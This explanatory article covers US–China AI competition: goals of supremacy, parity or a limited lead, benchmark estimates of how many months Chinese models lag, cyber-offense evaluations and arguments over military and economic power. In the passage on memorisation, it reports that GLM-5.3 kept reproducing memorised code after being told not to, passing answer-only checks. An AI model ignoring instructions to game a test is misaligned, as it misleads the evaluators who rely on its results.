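# US–China competition in AI and cybersecurity: supremacy, parity and defence policy

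## The rivalry, the technology and the two policy goals

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national security as well as economic growth. Companies in both countries build general-purpose AI systems, which can write programs, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The armed forces of both countries are adopting these systems. The two countries also compete over the chips the systems run on and over sales to foreign markets.

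US officials commonly describe AI competition with China as a race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the United States "an AI superpower" with China "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both remarks appear in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), whose two guests thought the word "race" too simple. Brandon Kirk Williams called the struggle "the defining geopolitical contest of the twenty-first century" in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). Chinese leaders also speak of competition. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" in a plan that DigiChina published in English as *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017).

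There is much less agreement on what winning would mean. The United States might try to get so far ahead that China could not catch up. It might settle for a balance in which neither country can use AI to defeat the other, or aim for a lead of a fixed size for a specific purpose. Each choice implies different defence budgets, export rules and diplomacy.

### Technical terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

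Compute means the chips and processing power used to train AI models and run them for customers. Much of it comes from graphics processing units, chips first designed for 3D video games that can process massive amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, the US company Nvidia designs the leading ones. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argues that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that talent, data and better algorithms count for little without enough of it. Anthropic uses this argument to support tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, a policy in which it has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers.

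The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the model's trained parameters, on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. David Edelman, a former White House official and a guest on the Brookings podcast, compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. For many open-weight models the recipe is incomplete, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer control who uses it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

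Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. A laboratory sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training material. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to US models on a large scale. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which may speed up progress as models improve. It matters to the policy debate because it could turn a small lead into a large one.

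A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have no fix ready.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before specified goods, software or technology go to specified foreign users. The US controls most relevant here cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

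President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" suggests a fake, so recent statements by US officials often use "SI" to mean AI.

### Chronology

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council releases its AI plan, with the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.
- 1 March 2021: the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence submits its final report after a unanimous vote, as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records.
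- October 2022: the Biden administration imposes its first wave of semiconductor export controls, a month before the release of ChatGPT, in Williams's account.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that Williams ranks with the best US models of the time.
- 7 April 2026: in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announces Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.
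- May 2026: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Beijing and agree to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).
- September 2026: at a summit in Washington the two leaders agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
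- November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns as head of Nvidia over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China, and soon returns to the post, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; a fourth meeting should follow in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

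### Supremacy, parity and a limited lead

Supremacy, also called dominance, is the policy goal of a lead so large that a rival cannot contest it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, made an early official case for winning the AI competition with China. Its 2021 *Final Report* warned that within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and US forces could lose their technical advantage. The chair, Eric Schmidt, and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote more bluntly in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and "must win" the competition with China, which they already considered a peer in many areas.

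Supremacy is defined by what China could still do about an American lead, so a high score on a test of models would not be enough to show that the United States had reached it. Chinese laboratories would have to be unable to close the gap however much they spent, or Chinese forces unable to make up for it by other means. The goal therefore requires China to accept second place indefinitely or to be incapable of leaving it. It also gives the leader no natural point at which to stop, because a country in an uncontested position has to keep defending it.

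One version of supremacy has an end point. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. An AI system that improved itself very quickly might provide such a lead, which would end the race. The commissioners had no such end point in mind and wrote that the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon.

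Vincent Carchidi and Mohammed Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, a study for the Middle East Institute, concluded that US strategy lacked "an explicit conception of AI supremacy" and that policy therefore tended to react to each new development. They proposed that a state has AI supremacy when it is better than any other at managing the whole chain of steps from basic research to commercial products at scale, then to defence applications, and finally to influence over how AI crosses borders.

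Their definition usefully covers more than laboratories, but it only ranks states. A state could lead by a small margin and hold supremacy in their sense while its rival remained fully able to contest the lead, so officials who adopted the definition would still not know how large a lead was enough. Carchidi and Soliman also wrote before DeepSeek R1 and Trump's second term, so their finding describes an earlier set of policies. Trump's remarks in September 2026, discussed below, partly answer whether it still holds.

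Parity is a condition in which neither side has an advantage it could use decisively, even if their capabilities are unequal. The United States could have better models and still be at parity with China, much as Cold War nuclear parity did not require identical arsenals. The two countries would reach parity when each government, assuming the worst about the other's AI, still expected to be able to defend itself or retaliate. This would require China, as well as the United States, to forgo any attempt at a decisive advantage and give some evidence that it had done so. Both could then stop trying to widen a lead, but they would still have to watch for surprises and keep their defences up to date.

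The official term closest to parity is the "strategic stability" of the May summit, though the two ideas are not very close. The White House fact sheet covers trade, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. Bessent, however, spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the China scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by stability. US officials promoted deals, while Chinese officials promoted a doctrine.

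The Shenzhen meeting in November was more specific about AI. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and added that US laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He saw no conflict between these positions. Two governments can agree on rules of conduct while one pursues supremacy, so such rules are weak evidence that either has accepted parity.

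The goal of a limited lead is to stay ahead by a stated margin for a stated purpose. The 2021 commission came close to this in one field when it urged the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in advanced microelectronics. Officials can measure this lead by counting chip generations, but "at least" sets only a minimum. Anthropic proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. Its stated purposes were to let democracies shape the rules for AI, to relieve laboratories of the pressure to release models before testing them properly, and to strengthen the US position in safety talks with China.

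A limited US lead requires less of China than US supremacy does. China would have to tolerate being behind and believe that the lead would not keep growing. Once the United States had this lead, it would only need to match China's pace, and it could stop altogether when the lead had served its purpose, for instance when reliable safety rules were in force on both sides.

A year's lead is a much larger gap in ability when models improve quickly than when they improve slowly, so a margin set in months does not fix the gap in ability. Anthropic also argues that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead. If that is right, a limited lead would tend to turn into supremacy even if no one decided that it should. In its Mythos announcement, the company leaned towards supremacy by calling for the United States and its allies to maintain a "decisive lead".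 *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, accused the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence.

By Trump's estimate, the United States already has the margin that Anthropic wants. In September 2026 he put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A supporter of a limited lead could accept both statements, since a country that slows down while its rival speeds up soon loses its lead. But Trump did not say how large a lead would be enough or what purpose, once achieved, would end the effort. On this point, at least, the gap that Carchidi and Soliman found in 2024 remained.

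### What a country could win

Talk of winning conflates three questions: who has the best model, who uses AI most widely, and who gains a military advantage from it. The same country need not lead in all three.

Which model is best gets the most attention as a question in the United States, where the leading laboratories aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Kyle Chan, the other guest on the Brookings podcast, described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He thinks they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, but that AGI is not their overriding goal.

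Edelman thought that power lies in this wider use, and cited 5G as a warning because the United States built 5G networks on a large scale and still ended up relying on hardware made elsewhere. He also knew of US companies that were uneasy about Chinese open models but ran them anyway, at about 5% of the cost of American ones. Anthropic ranks model quality above everything else, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

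An armed force can gain a large military advantage from a model far behind the frontier. Carchidi and Soliman give the example of Raven Sentry, a neural network that US intelligence analysts commissioned to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2020. It learned from records of past violence, weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Within months, about 70% of its highest-probability warnings were correct, which made it about as accurate as human analysts, and it was much faster. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army has procured DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, although it also says US models are better.

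Schmidt and Work judged in 2021 that the US government was a long way from being "AI-ready", even though US companies were among the best in the world. Their commission mainly blamed a shortage of skilled staff, but also slow purchasing and old digital infrastructure, none of which a better model would have fixed.

### From a lead in AI to a defence policy

The argument that the United States should seek supremacy for its security depends on six claims. Its advocates seldom state them separately, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

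1. The United States is ahead in frontier models and can stay ahead. Edelman observed that estimates of the lead range from three months to 18, depending on who gives them.

2. The lead lasts or grows, because good models help to build better ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held that advances in AI "build on themselves" and reward whoever moves first. The writer Dan Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if a US laboratory reaches superintelligence, in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*.

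3. The armed forces can turn better models into better operations before China catches up. Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability into the field in "weeks, not years". That may be true of a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. It is harder to believe of anything that needs new equipment, new training or a new budget, which is most of what the commission asked for.

4. The resulting military advantage is decisive, or at least large enough to change what China's leaders dare to do. Wang doubts it, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen's reply is that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War and perhaps much less in the Cold War, so that the answer depends on which of the two the present rivalry resembles.

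5. The pursuit of the lead does not create dangers worse than those it removes. Laboratories in a close race may cut back on safety testing. Edelman worries more about an accident, such as a downed aircraft in an incident involving AI that nobody can explain, which could grow into a war because commanders have less time to decide and to talk.

6. The government has tools that can secure the lead at an acceptable price. Chan's judgement of the chip controls is mixed: they slow Chinese laboratories now, and they have also given China's chip industry a strong reason to do without American suppliers.

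The case for supremacy depends on all six claims being true. The case for a limited lead does not require a decisive advantage, but the extra months must allow something definite, such as repairing software before an attacker finds the flaws. Someone who favours parity can accept that the United States is ahead, and even that it will stay ahead, but still deny that it could use the lead to defeat a nuclear-armed rival or that trying would be worth the risk.

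## How far ahead the United States is, and how the gap is measured

The main public measurements of 2026 all put the best US models ahead of the best Chinese ones, by between two and ten months. President Trump's estimate of a year or more is above that range. Evaluators' estimates of how far one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trails range from two to eight months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

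### How to compute a lag in months

An evaluator runs a Chinese model and a series of US models on the same set of tests, known as benchmarks, and finds the earliest US model that scored at least as high as the Chinese one. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the US government, has published several such comparisons. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

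With many tests, the evaluator has to merge the scores into one number. CAISI borrows a technique from exam design called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

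The same gap in index points can correspond to different numbers of months, depending on whose progress is used as the measure. The research group Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its own index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, are also roughly 8 points apart.

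Like many evaluators, Epoch compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons are nearly equivalent because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. Evaluators also tend to publish soon after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. The gap then grows with each new US model until the next Chinese one appears.

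### General ability

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) compared release dates using the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index and found a gap of 2.2 months.

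CAISI's individual scores show where the difference comes from. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, practically the same as GPT-5.5, and it was only a few points behind on science questions. It fell far behind on three other tests:

- 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles
- 44% against 78% on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language
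- 32% against 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 hacking challenges

Critics in a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the evaluation "a hit piece" and attacked the choice of held-out benchmarks, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The complaint has some merit. CAISI has not published PortBench, so outsiders cannot check the result, and it estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It also gave each of the five fields equal weight, although ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in the results, so one set of puzzles could count for as much as three mathematics contests. The formula also assumes that a model has a single ability, which poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at long programming jobs.

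CAISI has good answers to some of these criticisms. It committed to the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The mathematics contests were too easy to separate the leading models. CAISI also has a reason to keep some questions secret, since a developer may train on published ones, deliberately or not.

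Independent work has produced similar results. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported the same figures from Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The critics have cast more doubt on the exact figure of eight months than on the finding that V4 Pro does worse on unfamiliar work.

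CAISI put the US lead over GLM-5.2 at six months in June, two months less than its April figure for DeepSeek. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that China gained ground, because CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with a median guess of six months, and that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

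### Cyber ability

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

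AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 successive steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. V4 Pro lagged further on The Last Ones, falling short of a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

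In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported the results, in steps and exploits, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven.

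The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An average score would hide that difference, which matters a great deal to an attacker. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than their estimates for other models.

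Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI estimated that it trailed leading US systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 was about cyber, while the eight-month estimate for V4 Pro covered all five fields, so comparing them does not show that China halved the gap in four months. CAISI had already found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, so on CAISI's figures the cyber lag did not change between June and August.

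Anthropic's tests are consistent with the four-month gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) likened GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, The Straits Times reported.

Epoch AI estimated a longer lag than CAISI did for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The main reason for the difference is probably that Epoch combines different tests from CAISI's. The starting date may also matter, because counting back from Epoch's publication in mid-October instead of the model's release in August would add about two months. A third evaluator, the security firm Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks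 at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | General | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Cyber, short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | General | 3.4 |
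| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber, short tasks and networks | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | thezvi | General | At least 4, median guess 6 |

### What the number of months hides

Measuring the gap by release dates leaves out models that laboratories have finished but not released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic typically take months. If a US company held a model back for three months and a Chinese company held one back for a week, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of nearly seven. However, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests, so it does not always release a model within days.

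The hidden part of the lead may also be growing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied progress inside Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models.

Measuring the gap in months also leaves out cost. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, which would make up for some of its weakness where failed attempts do no harm. CAISI found a much smaller saving because it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model of similar ability. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than that model.

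The amount of computing a tester allows can affect a model's measured performance more than the model's age does. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers gave it a bigger computing budget and let it retry its failures, that rose to 10.5 hours. The same research found that this task length doubles every 5.7 months, so the increase equals about ten months of progress.

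Distillation also makes the lag hard to interpret. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. thezvi thought that distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but "nothing close to the whole story". To the extent that a laboratory relies on distillation, a short lag shows how quickly it can follow a US model, but little about how far it would get alone or whether it could take the lead.

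A model may also score well by reproducing answers it has memorised. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so. A test that checks only the final answer would count those runs as successes.

### From months to a ratio

The faster models improve, the bigger the difference six months makes. METR measures this progress with a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,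 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

Suppose the US horizon doubles every d months and China's follows the same curve L months later. The US horizon doubles L/d times in those L months, so it is 2^(L/d) times as long as China's.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
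| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

If the best US model can handle a 27-hour task, a rival six months behind can handle one of about 15 hours at the old pace of progress and about 8.5 hours at the new one. The table also shows that a lag can halve without changing the ratio between the two models' task lengths, which is 2.2 for both an eight-month lag at the old pace and a four-month lag at the new one. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors although "the months are denser now".

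The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that both countries are on the same curve. It also combines a lag from one set of tests with a doubling time from another. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes from mostly software tasks, and cyber ability may not grow at the same rate. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a six-month lag is a ratio of only 2.1.

The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that shifted both countries' horizons by the same factor would not change the ratio between them, so the ratio is more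 reliable than either horizon.

But a time horizon does not measure power. A model that can handle tasks three times as long does not make an army three times as strong or a cyberattack three times as damaging, and it may not even do three times as much office work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

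### Claims of parity and of a widening lead

Shrivastava's *What is Kimi K3, an open AI model challenging OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found open models at "near parity" with closed ones in coding, following instructions and general knowledge. Mozilla found closed models still ahead in reasoning, retrieving information from long texts and carrying out complex tasks on their own. Mozilla promotes open models, but its findings fit quite well with the benchmark results for Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests working with a computer through typed commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On Program Bench, it scored 31.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 65%.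 On ExploitGym, a cyber test, it scored less than half as much as Astra.

According to the data, the two countries are nearly equal on some kinds of work but not overall. The data cannot show whether they have reached strategic parity, because no benchmark measures whether a country could use its advantage decisively. The data also do not cover adoption, which is a separate area of competition.

The forecast that China will soon catch up deserves little weight, because it depends on how fast the frontier is assumed to be improving. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla had used METR's data to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla also estimated that the capability of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would draw level in less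 than a year. But METR's newer estimate of the frontier's doubling time is 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would not be catching up.

The evidence for a widening lead is also mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. But the midpoint of AISI's range for the cyber lag fell from eight months to five and a half. If the doubling time for cyber ability shortened from seven months to 3.6, as it did for METR's tasks, the US advantage grew from 2.2 times to 2.9 times even as the lag shrank. If the doubling time stayed constant at 5.7 months, the advantage fell from 2.6 times to 2.0 times. Nobody has published a measurement that would show which of these happened.

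Trump claims that the United States leads by a year, and Anthropic wants a lead of that size. The measured gaps are shorter, so a year's lead would require US laboratories to have unreleased models that are more advanced than their released ones. The private tests found a lag of eight to ten months, so the laboratories would have to be holding back another two to four months of progress, which is plausible. The public indices show a lag of only three or four months, so they would have to be holding back eight or nine.

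## Whether a lead in AI turns into national power

Better models do not automatically give a country a stronger army or a richer economy. Even so, in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, cited by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, pointed out that the commission gave no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

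A programme on that scale makes sense only if being first is worth a great deal. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Most people who want the United States to stay ahead are seeking less than that, but their argument has a similar structure.

### The case for seeking a lead

1. AI will transform military and economic power. Bostrom's concept presupposes that a technological lead can be this powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would do decades of weapons research in a few years.

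2. An early lead compounds, because the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if this happened fast enough. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors.

3. Rivals cannot quickly copy the leader. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think that this will be true only if the United States makes it true, by protecting its laboratories and restricting access to its chips and models.

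4. An authoritarian leader in AI would be worse than a democratic one. Both make this claim about the Chinese Communist Party in particular.

In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 that combine the four claims. In the scenario it wants, Washington has tightened the chip controls and disrupted distillation, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further ahead. When a US laboratory makes a big advance, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the US lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

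In the scenario it warns about, Chinese models are only a few months behind US models. China adopts AI faster at home, Huawei and Alibaba supply cheap data centres to much of the developing world, and Chinese military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure.

The scenarios illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, because Anthropic chose their outcomes. The scenario Anthropic fears depends mainly on adoption, although the company ranks model quality above adoption.

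### Military power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

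The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead would equal at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage. If AI only doubled the pace, the same lead would equal four to six years. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if research ran 40 times as fast as now.

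The coalition also had the limited aim of driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq as cases where a much stronger United States failed to get the political result it wanted. That is too harsh on the Iraq war, since US forces did overthrow Saddam Hussein, but controlling the country afterwards was much harder than defeating its army.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even those, because better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that every such threat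 would prompt countermeasures, many of them available to a state without AGI. Such a state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, build decoys, move its forces at random, or hide small warheads in the attacker's own country.

Fearon adds that a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. Even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably tell a leader how likely the strike was to succeed. He cites North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it can destroy cities. If he is right, even enormous economic growth would not enable either the United States or China to conquer the other.

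The best reply to Fearon is that countermeasures may arrive too late. In an example from an OpenAI paper, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines by then. But the attacker faces delays too. The example is about scientific progress, and finding submarines also requires working sensors in the ocean. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

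Fearon's argument is strong when applied to conquest but weaker when applied to smaller uses of force. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A lead in AI could therefore decide a limited war without giving the leading country a decisive strategic advantage.

### Economic power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that inventing a technology first matters less than using it widely. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It keeps improving, almost every industry can use it, and its benefits depend on further inventions in those industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he argues that in past industrial revolutions, the country that spread such technologies through its whole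 economy became the next leading economic power.

The United States rose before the First World War without dominating the main inventions in electricity and chemicals. Ding attributes its success to the use of machine tools in almost every branch of industry. He cites Japan as a cautionary example, because it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the late twentieth century and many experts expected it to threaten US economic leadership. Japanese productivity growth kept up with America's in industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in industries that used it.

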